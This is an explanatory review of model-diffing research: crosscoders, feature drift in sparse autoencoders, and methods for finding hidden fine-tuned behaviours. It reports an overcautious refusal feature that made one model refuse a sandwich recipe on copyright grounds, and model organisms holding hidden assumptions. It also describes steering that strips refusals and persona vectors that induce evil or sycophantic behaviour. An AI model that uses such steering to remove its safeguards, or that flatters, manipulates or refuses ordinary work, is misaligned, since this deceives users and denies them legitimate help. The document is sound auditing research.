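A reference catalogue has no entry for a danger that nobody has seen. Ordinary safety tests have the same gap, because people write them to measure risks they have already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws. Programmers avoid that search with a "diff" tool, which shows only the lines changed since the last version they trusted. Model diffing applies the same idea to AI models, with evaluators looking for whatever a new model contains that an older or more familiar one does not.

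To find features that have no known counterpart, evaluators need to describe the new model and the model they compare it with in the same terms. An SAE trained on one model can describe another only with the features it has already learned, and two SAEs trained separately learn many different features even when they are trained on the same model. A crosscoder is meant to avoid both problems by learning one dictionary of features from two models at once.

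### How a crosscoder compares two models

A researcher runs the same text through models A and B and collects pairs of activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$. The crosscoder's encoder turns each pair into a single list of feature strengths $f_i$. The decoder has two directions for each feature, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, and uses the same strengths to rebuild both activations as $\hat{x}^A$ and $\hat{x}^B$. In the version studied by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, training minimizes the average of

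$$\lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big).$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If a feature helps to rebuild only model A's activations, training shrinks $d_i^B$ towards zero. The lengths of the two directions therefore indicate which model uses the feature, and researchers summarize them as the relative decoder norm,

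$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to model A, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to model B, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it.

### False differences and missed ones

The relative decoder norm can wrongly mark many features as exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version. The paper's crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a closer check. The paper traced the false differences to two effects of the sparsity penalty.

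The penalty can erase a weak direction completely. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the feature's strength is 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.4. For each model, training minimizes $(c - d)^2 + 0.4d$, where $c$ is the concept's true length and $d$ is the length of the learned direction. The best $d$ is $c - 0.2$, or zero if that would be negative. The learned direction therefore has length 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the concept looks new even though the base model already had it.

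The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two copies, one for each model. At activation strength 1, a shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. Two exclusive copies, each with one direction of length 1, together add the same amount, so the penalty does not prevent the split.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much a supposedly exclusive feature helped explain the other model's activations. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring features across a batch of text. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on the lengths, and it discourages splitting a concept because that uses two of the limited places. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat model passed the check. They included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's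 own feelings, and several for different kinds of refusal.

Crosscoders also tend to miss real differences between models, because a shared feature reduces the error in two models and an exclusive feature in only one. Suppose that, in each model it serves, a feature reduces the error by 5 and adds a sparsity penalty of 2. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 6 and an exclusive one by 3. If the dictionary is too small for all the models' concepts, shared features take up most of it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that the crosscoder then learns an exclusive feature only if it is active often, which may be because it covers several unrelated patterns. In the real models they compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret.

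Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that BatchTopK does not remove this bias. They measured how much of the difference between the two Gemma models' next-token predictions each method could account for. The crosscoder's reconstruction accounted for 60 percent, and so did the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct. An SAE trained on the differences between the two models' activations accounted for 88 percent. However, subtracting activations makes sense only if both models use the same dimensions for the same purposes, as a base model and its chat version largely do, so comparing models from different developers requires another approach.

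### A dictionary with three sections

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders to diff models with different architectures. In its standard crosscoder for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, no feature was completely exclusive to one model. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), comparing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, similarly did not produce the usual clear separation into two exclusive groups of features and a shared one.

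Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the dictionary before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has a section $I_A$ for model A, a section $I_B$ for model B and a shared section $I_S$. Leaving out offsets, it minimizes the average of

$$\Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

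where the last term reactivates dead features. A feature in $I_A$ plays no part in rebuilding model B's activations, so it no longer has to be useful to both models to keep its place. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5 percent reserved for each model and 90 percent shared. BatchTopK kept an average of 200 active per token.

This design makes the relative decoder norm uninformative. Every feature in $I_A$ has a value of exactly 1 by construction, whether or not model B has the same concept. The exclusive sections also stay the same size however few real differences there are, so training can fill the spare places with concepts that both models share. Running a DFC on two identical models would show how often this happens. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, includes a comparable safeguard. It accepts a crosscoder's distinctions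 only if the crosscoder finds at least twice as many specific features as a null version.

Different tokenizers also make models harder to compare. Llama's tokenizer might keep "1989" as one token while Qwen's splits it into "198" and "9", so the models' activations don't line up. Jiralerspong and Bricken decode the tokens back into text and compare them. If "1989" and "198" don't match, their algorithm extends the shorter piece by a token and compares again. Once the pieces match, it pairs the activations of their final tokens, on the assumption that the final activation summarizes the whole piece. The algorithm aligned about 99 percent of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models. Most failures were chats with special characters, such as emoji or unusual quotation marks. Lan and colleagues could compare only models with the same tokenizer, so the algorithm considerably widens the choice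 of models.

### Recovering planted differences

Nobody knows the full list of concepts that one real model has and another lacks, so Jiralerspong and Bricken began with artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions. Each of two artificial models had 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed the second model's concept directions through a random affine map.

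The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It also outperformed an earlier remedy by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which reserves some features for frequent shared patterns. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably normal in a language model. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

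The DFC also usually produced more false positives, which were exclusive features that matched either shared concepts or nothing. The test was simpler than a real comparison, because each artificial concept was either fully available to a model or missing from it. In a real comparison, one model may represent a concept more weakly than the other, or split it among several features.

### The exclusivity score

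To check exclusivity in real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a feature's effect carries over to the other model. They trained a stitching map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to convert the feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, using three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is

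$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}.$$

In one example, steering made Llama talk about floating islands and resorts. Steering Qwen with the converted direction made it repeat phrases about "the user" instead. The similarity was 1, so the feature received the maximum exclusivity score of 5.

The DFC's exclusive features received a score of 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, many of which received a 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs. This is some evidence that the DFC is better at separating features that do not transfer.

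But a feature can fail to transfer because the map is poor. When Chen and colleagues mapped a direction for answering in Greek into a larger Gemma model, the mapped direction almost never worked, although the larger model's own Greek direction worked well. The smaller model's Greek feature would have looked exclusive by the exclusivity score. Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula for converting a direction also adds the map's offset. An offset applies to whole activations and cancels out of the difference between two of them, so adding it to a direction could distort the result.

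The score is weak evidence of what a model knows. In a random sample of features with perfect scores, Llama's included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included features for leap years and the web framework Django. Both models very likely have all of these concepts.

### What the comparisons of real models found

For each comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Claude labelled the features and flagged those that might matter for safety. The researchers then tested promising features by steering.

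The researchers found a feature in Qwen connected with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Turning the feature down made the model answer more truthfully, and turning it up produced propaganda. Qwen's section also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. A feature in Llama made Llama assert American superiority, even when the prompt asked it to describe Italy. When converted for use in the other model, the CCP and American features had almost no effect over 30 prompts each.

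Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political differences because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models. They had not expected the feature they found in their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which controlled whether GPT-OSS refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Turning it down made the model attempt song lyrics it would otherwise have refused to write. Most of the text was invented and soon became incoherent, so the feature controlled refusal but not the ability to recall the lyrics.

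This is the best evidence that a crosscoder can reveal a difference that nobody thought to test. It is a modest example of an unknown danger, because the behaviour was a precaution and anyone could have noticed it by asking both models for lyrics. The researchers also found a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model and present it as a replication, but DeepSeek made this model by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the two findings are not independent.

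The crosscoder did not find the same features in every run. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with exclusive sections of different sizes and, for the 5 percent version, with three random seeds:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
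| Chinese lending | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | not found | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | not found | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |

Anthropic describes the main results as reasonably consistent, since the CCP feature appeared in all five DFC runs and the American one in four. The narrower features are a better guide to what an evaluator might miss. A feature that appears in two thirds of runs has a 96 percent chance of appearing in at least one of three independent runs. If it appears in a third of runs, the chance is 70 percent. Training each crosscoder took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, but each experiment required about 500,000 queries to Claude for labelling, so repeated runs soon become expensive.

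### Carrying a persona from Llama to Qwen

A crosscoder can find meaningful differences only if its shared section lines up the concepts the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors, which are directions that give a model a character trait when added to its activations. They derived vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama without an SAE or a crosscoder, then translated them for Qwen.

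To translate a vector $v^A$, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of those features, with more weight on the closer matches:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

Finally, they rescaled $v^B$ to the length of the original vector. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user, much as the original did in Llama. The hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil trait also carried over, but the vector made Llama's answers nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative.

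No single feature closely matched any of the three vectors. The highest cosine similarities were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, well above the roughly 0.08 expected for the closest of 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The ten features chosen for the evil vector included ones for sadistic violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures.

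The experiment is encouraging for reference catalogues because it transferred known harmful directions between models from different developers with different tokenizers. However, the evidence consists of example answers, not success rates over many prompts. It also concerns steering, while an evaluator would need to know whether the translated direction is unusually active in a model that already has the trait.

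### Exclusive features without a difference in behaviour

Most features in the exclusive sections did not mark a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, each model's section had 6,553 features. Removing dead features and those whose labels predicted their activity poorly left 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. Claude flagged 251 of the remaining Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as possibly important, mostly because they concerned violence, sexual content or hacking.

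Many of the flagged features had a close equivalent in the other model's exclusive section. For example, both sections had features for jailbreaks, medical misinformation and psychological manipulation. When Jiralerspong and Bricken gave the models prompts that should activate such features, both models refused in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The DFC could also have split shared concepts into two copies, as crosscoders with a sparsity penalty do. The distinction matters to an evaluator because the first explanation describes a real difference between the models and the second an error in the dictionary.

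Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no direct linear equivalent in the other. The CCP feature does not imply that Llama is unaware of the party's positions. Likewise, if a feature for exploiting software flaws appeared in only one model's section, that would not show that the other model cannot exploit them.

A shared feature doesn't show that two models are equally capable either. If a new model is dangerous because it combines familiar skills better, even a perfect crosscoder could classify all the relevant features as shared. An evaluator who examined only the exclusive features would then miss them.

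### The case for accepting false positives

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should tolerate many false positives, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. They recommend using the crosscoder to list candidate features and then checking them with steering and behavioural tests.

The argument is sound if the list contains most of the real dangers and evaluators have time to check it. Claude's flagged features number 602, down from 13,106, but if each took half an hour to investigate, checking them all would take about 300 hours. Evaluators would probably accept this for a major release but not for every small update.

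It is less certain that the list contains most of the dangers. The evidence for the DFC's higher recall comes from artificial data. In the real comparison, several features appeared in only some runs, and no one knows how many never appeared. The method also cannot find a difference that does not show up in the web text and chats used for training.

The filtering step also partly reintroduces the reliance on known dangers that model diffing is supposed to avoid. The crosscoder learns features without a list of dangers, but the prompt for Claude includes familiar categories such as discrimination, deception and violence, along with a catch-all for any other concerning pattern. Claude could still discard a feature that represents an unfamiliar danger if its label sounded harmless. Checking a random sample of the features that Claude did not flag would give some idea of how often this happens.

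### Small changes in a fine-tuned model

A new model is often a fine-tuned version of one that evaluators already know, which is a difficult case for crosscoders. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found similar features on both sides of the comparison. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that narrow fine-tuning may change activations only slightly and on few tokens. The change then contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder tends not to learn it, even if its effect on behaviour is large.

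They added a loss term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations and prevents shared features from helping with that prediction. To make the difference easier to see, they also had each model answer ordinary prompts and trained the crosscoder on the answers. They tested the method on ten model organisms, including models with emergent misalignment and models trained to believe false facts. For each organism, they examined the three features most exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

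In all ten cases, at least one of the three was relevant to what the model had learned, judging by steering and the text that activated it. The earlier design with reserved shared features succeeded in six cases, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in at most half. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the new loss term did not create false differences.

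These are strong results, but the researchers knew what each organism had learned, which made relevant features easier to recognise. By default, they included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, although leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. The approach worked less well on a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences, where steering with the relevant feature had only weak effects on unrelated prompts. A method that uses activation differences without an SAE identified that preference better and did about as well on the other kinds of organism.

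### Comparing outputs with a language model

Evaluators can also look for unexpected differences by reading what two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of automating this. Both start from the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations and produce statements such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

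In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group. The other method ran the prompts and answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE features were active on the answers. It then selected the features whose frequency differed most between the two sets and turned them into statements. The experiment does not test crosscoders, because this SAE describes Llama's activity as it processes the text and gives no access to the internals of the models being compared.

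A language model judged the statements on 500 new prompts. Across three comparisons, the two methods scored about equally on how often the described behaviour appeared, how reliably the statement identified the right model, and how interesting it was. The method without an SAE gave more general descriptions. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that one used more tables, while the SAE-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens.

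Both methods detected harmful advice in a Qwen model trained on risky financial recommendations. Only the method without an SAE detected that the model's average answer had shortened from 496 tokens to 68. For Gemini, the SAE-based method more explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation.

Neither method detected the planted behaviour in the third comparison. Researchers had fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume that its user was female, but the model never stated this assumption in its answers to the test prompts. Both methods instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Prompts that invited the model to mention the user's gender might have exposed the assumption, but an evaluator would have needed to suspect it before writing them.

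Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations could have revealed the assumption. A crosscoder would be a natural way to test this, because it might learn a feature for the assumption even if the assumption never appeared in the model's output. But the assumption came from narrow fine-tuning, and standard crosscoders perform worst on narrowly fine-tuned models.

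## What feature drift is and how it is measured

Krampis and colleagues propose monitoring a model by comparing it with later versions of itself. Most research on such comparisons uses checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers use "feature drift" for three kinds of change between versions. A feature can become more or less active while the SAE's dictionary stays fixed. A feature's direction can change when researchers retrain the SAE on the later version. The dictionary as a whole can also stop describing the model.

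### Activity, direction and fit

Suppose researchers run the same $N$ tokens through versions 0 and $t$ of a model and encode both sets of activations with one SAE. If $z_{n,i}(t)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $n$ in version $t$, the feature's activity drift is

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i(t) - \bar z_i(0), \qquad \bar z_i(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{n,i}(t).$$

A positive value means the feature has become more active on average. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, and Wang and colleagues used the same difference to search for persona features in GPT-4o.

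Directional drift compares two SAEs, one for each version. If $d_i(0)$ and $d_i(t)$ are the directions of feature $i$ in the two SAEs, the drift is

$$\delta_i = 1 - \cos\big(d_i(0),\, d_i(t)\big).$$

It is 0 if the direction has not moved and 1 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. The formula makes sense only if number $i$ refers to the same feature in both SAEs. Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so researchers usually start the second SAE from the weights of the first.

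Loss of fit is a property of the whole dictionary. It is the rise in unexplained variance, $U$ (1 minus the explained variance), when the old SAE reconstructs the new version's activations:

$$\Delta U = U(t) - U(0).$$

Feature activity can change even when the SAE still fits the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that links images with text. Standard fine-tuning moved the model's activations away from what the original SAE could describe. With a penalty for moving activations, unexplained variance stayed low, but the model still changed which features it used. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a severe loss of fit over a longer period. An SAE trained on Pythia-160M's final output weights could not reconstruct the output weights from early checkpoints.

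### One average, several changes

Activity drift reduces a feature's behaviour to one average, which is the product of two quantities that Gerasimov and colleagues measure separately. One is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, $\omega_i$. The other is its mean strength on those tokens, $\mu_i$:

$$\bar z_i = \omega_i \, \mu_i.$$

Suppose a feature is active on 10 percent of tokens at strength 2, so its mean activation is 0.2, and fine-tuning raises that mean to 0.5. The feature may now be active on 25 percent of tokens at the same strength, or on the same 10 percent at strength 5. The table also includes a case in which the feature is active on entirely different tokens after fine-tuning.

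| Version | Share of tokens | Strength when active | Mean | Average absolute change | Correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | | |
| Active more often | 25% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| More strongly active | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Active on other tokens | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.11 |

A feature that is active more often is activating in new contexts, so an evaluator should read the new passages to see whether the old label still fits. If a feature is only stronger, its label probably still fits, but it may have more influence on the output. In the last row, the label is probably wrong even though the activity drift is zero.

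Other measures can separate these cases. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which uses a frozen SAE to limit unwanted changes as a model learns new tasks, averages the absolute change on each token. This detects the feature that has moved but can't distinguish the two features in the middle rows. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, correlates each feature's activity in two versions token by token. The correlation does distinguish them, but it would show no change in the feature that has become two and a half times as strong. A drift report therefore needs at least the frequency, the strength and the correlation.

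Duan's experiments also show that features can drift without further training. Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, altered features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B even where overall prediction quality barely changed. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarizes this work and reports that most of the affected features were blurred rather than destroyed. Deleting small weights until prediction quality fell by a similar amount damaged largely the same features, with an overlap of 0.79 to 0.86. Some features therefore seem fragile under quite different changes, so drift in one of them is weak evidence about what caused the drift.

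### Old features in new roles

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning creates new features or uses existing ones in new ways. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features at three depths in the base versions of six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, then ran the same SAEs, without retraining, on the chat versions.

Unexplained variance rose by about 5 percent when the base models processed chats instead of web text, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the chat models processed the same chats. Changing the text had more effect than changing the weights, so an evaluator who compared an old model on last year's conversations with a new model on this year's could easily mistake a change in users for a change in the model.

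*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an early transfer experiment, had found that base SAEs often work on chat models, and researchers attributed this to the similarity of the two models' activations. To test that explanation, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens they computed an explained ratio and an intersection ratio,

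$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

where $F$ is the set of features active on a token. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation is closer to it than the base activation is. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Because each SAE keeps 100 features per token, the two versions had only about 18 to 67 of them in common.

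Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones. Their results support the claim about recombination better than the claim that no new concepts are learned. On the selected tokens, the reconstruction error was still 30 to 70 percent as large as the change being reconstructed. Some of that error is the ordinary inaccuracy of an SAE, but some could come from a new direction that the SAE doesn't capture. SAEs trained directly on the chat models also did about 9 percent better than the reused ones, with only a quarter as much training data.

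A case study of refusal gives more direct evidence that old features can take on new roles. In each version of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers identified the 64 features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the directions of the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, a single direction that earlier work showed to control refusals.

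The approximation from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction, but it was enough to control refusal. Removing it from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Removing the approximation from the base model's list left the share at about 70 percent. Adding the chat model's version made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests tested, while adding the base model's version almost never caused a refusal.

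All of these directions came from an SAE trained on the base model, so fine-tuning can produce a new safety behaviour largely with features the base model already had. The overlap of five features is harder to interpret because the two models received the instructions in different formats. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, while the base model received it followed by a line break, and the researchers recorded activity on the last token of each. Some of the difference between the lists may therefore come from the format. Testing both models with both formats would separate the effect of format from that of fine-tuning.

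### Similar activations with different features

A frozen SAE's features can show large changes where the raw activations look almost the same. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. Chopra then compared each copy with the original on the same text, first by raw activations and then by the activity of the SAE's features. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training for the SAE with 262,144 features.

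| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The study's introduction gives an even lower figure, 0.51, for sentence inference at layer 22, probably from one of the two smaller SAEs that Chopra also tested. Chopra interprets the gap between raw and feature similarity as a large change in meaning that the raw activations do not show. He argues that because the SAE was frozen, any change in its output must reflect a real change in the model.

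Raw cosine similarity can conceal a change. Suppose every activation contains a constant part of length 10 and a part of length 2 that depends on the token and carries the information. If fine-tuning turns the activation (10, 2, 0) into (10, 0, 2), the cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96, although the part that depends on the token has changed completely. SAEs subtract an offset before encoding, which can remove much of the constant part. Chopra could have measured how much of the gap comes from this by subtracting the average activation before computing the raw similarity.

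### How thresholds magnify small shifts

The gap could also come from the SAE itself. Chopra's SAEs use a rule called JumpReLU, which sets a feature's score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose four features each have a threshold of 1, and a small shift in the activation changes their scores as follows:

$$(1.05,\ 1.05,\ 0.95,\ 0.95) \;\to\; (0.95,\ 0.95,\ 1.05,\ 1.05).$$

The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.995. The threshold changes them to (1.05, 1.05, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.05, 1.05), which have a similarity of 0. Each score changed by about a tenth, but in the SAE's output two features have disappeared and two others have replaced them.

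TopK SAEs have the same problem, except that the threshold depends on the competition. If $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $a_{-i,(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest score among all the other features, then feature $i$ is active only when its margin

$$m_i = a_i - a_{-i,(k)}$$

is positive. A feature can therefore switch off although its own score has not changed, because another feature has overtaken it.

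Features near their activation thresholds can appear to drift even when the model has not changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether features stay active when a text is paraphrased. In a public JumpReLU SAE for a Gemma model, 61.8 percent of the active features closest to their thresholds became inactive, compared with 1.5 percent of those farthest away. In the TopK SAEs studied, rare features were often close to the cutoff when active, so the apparent drift of rare features, which include many that matter for safety, is likely to be especially noisy.

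Thresholds could therefore account for a good part of the fall to 0.51, but nobody has measured how much. A suitable control would be to add random noise, with the same average size as the shift caused by fine-tuning, to the original model's activations and run the result through the SAE. If feature similarity also fell to about 0.5, we could learn little about fine-tuning in particular from the fall to 0.51. Comparing the encoder's scores before the threshold is applied would also help.

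Chopra perturbed the original activations along the main directions of the fine-tuning shift, not along random ones. For each direction that switched unusually many features on or off, Chopra looked up the labels of the ten features that switched most often. Some of the study's broader claims rest on these small samples. At layer 22, 40 percent of the disrupted features in the sentence-inference model concerned code, which is unrelated to the task, but that is four features out of ten. Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than late ones, because it disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. With ten features per direction, those counts represent three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

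A threshold can also hide drift. If a feature's score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the threshold is 1, the SAE outputs zero both times. Activity drift averaged over many tokens is less sensitive to noise from threshold crossings than a token-by-token cosine or intersection ratio, because upward and downward crossings partly cancel out. However, real changes in opposite directions cancel out too.

### What reinforcement learning changed

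Du and colleagues used such averages to study reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward when the model tried to solve problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and compared 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, such as a pair of tags.

Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one SAE on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints and then freezes it, rather than using an SAE from the starting model. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, and the dictionary may include features that exist only in later checkpoints. They measured drift on the last token of each prompt, so differences in the models' own answers could not affect it.

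About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that became more active responded mostly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step and the symbols that mark off formulas. Those that became less active responded to the people, objects and units in the problems, or to connecting text. The change was gradual and largest near the model's output, though about 86 percent of the total amplification happened in the first 50 of 600 steps.

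To test whether the amplified features mattered, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the starting model's activations. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 19 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The share that were correct in any format rose less, from 27.5 to 33 percent, compared with 31 percent after reinforcement learning. In this short training run, the model therefore mostly learned to present answers it could already find. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30 to 41 percent, which suggests some improvement in reasoning too.

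Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy from 36 to 24 percent regardless of format, while removing a comparison set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. The arithmetic features they list differ from those they name as having drifted most, so an evaluator who examined only the features that drifted most could miss ones the model relies on.

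The directions of change were fairly consistent between training runs. Across four training algorithms, the rank correlation between the drifts of all features averaged 0.42. The sizes of the changes are less clear. The largest drift at layer 27 was 0.060 in a comparison of layers, but one feature at that layer had a drift of 0.47 in a comparison of training runs. The two analyses may use different scales.

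A more serious limitation is that the SAE left 52 percent of the variance in activations unexplained at the start and 54 percent at the end. Du and colleagues reasonably cite the small rise as evidence that the dictionary did not deteriorate, but changes in the unexplained variance, which is more than half of the total, would not show up in their results.

### Refitting the dictionary at each checkpoint

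A fixed dictionary is less suitable for following a model's training from the start, because early and late checkpoints differ so much. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAE-Track, a method that refits the SAE at each checkpoint instead. The first SAE is trained on the first checkpoint. Each later SAE starts from the weights of the one before it and trains briefly on activations from the next checkpoint. In one example with Pythia-410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens and the later ones on 5 to 15 million each. Each feature keeps its number from one SAE to the next, so researchers can follow its meaning and direction.

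At the start of training, one feature was active on the word "firm", whether it meant "resolute" or "company". By the end, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies, mostly law firms. Features for single words often existed from the beginning, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Some features changed their meaning altogether, so a feature's label may no longer apply even if its number stays the same.

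To measure directional drift, Xu and colleagues compared each feature's direction with its final direction. Most directions changed little at first, then turned quickly towards their final positions and levelled off. Many kept turning after the text that activated the feature had stopped changing. Xu and colleagues conclude that a feature's meaning can stabilize before its direction does.

They justify refitting with a proof that a single training step moves an activation by less than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ if the learning rate is small enough and some other conditions hold. In the Pythia example, however, most of the later SAEs are 5,000 training steps apart, so by the same argument an activation could move by up to $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$ between them.

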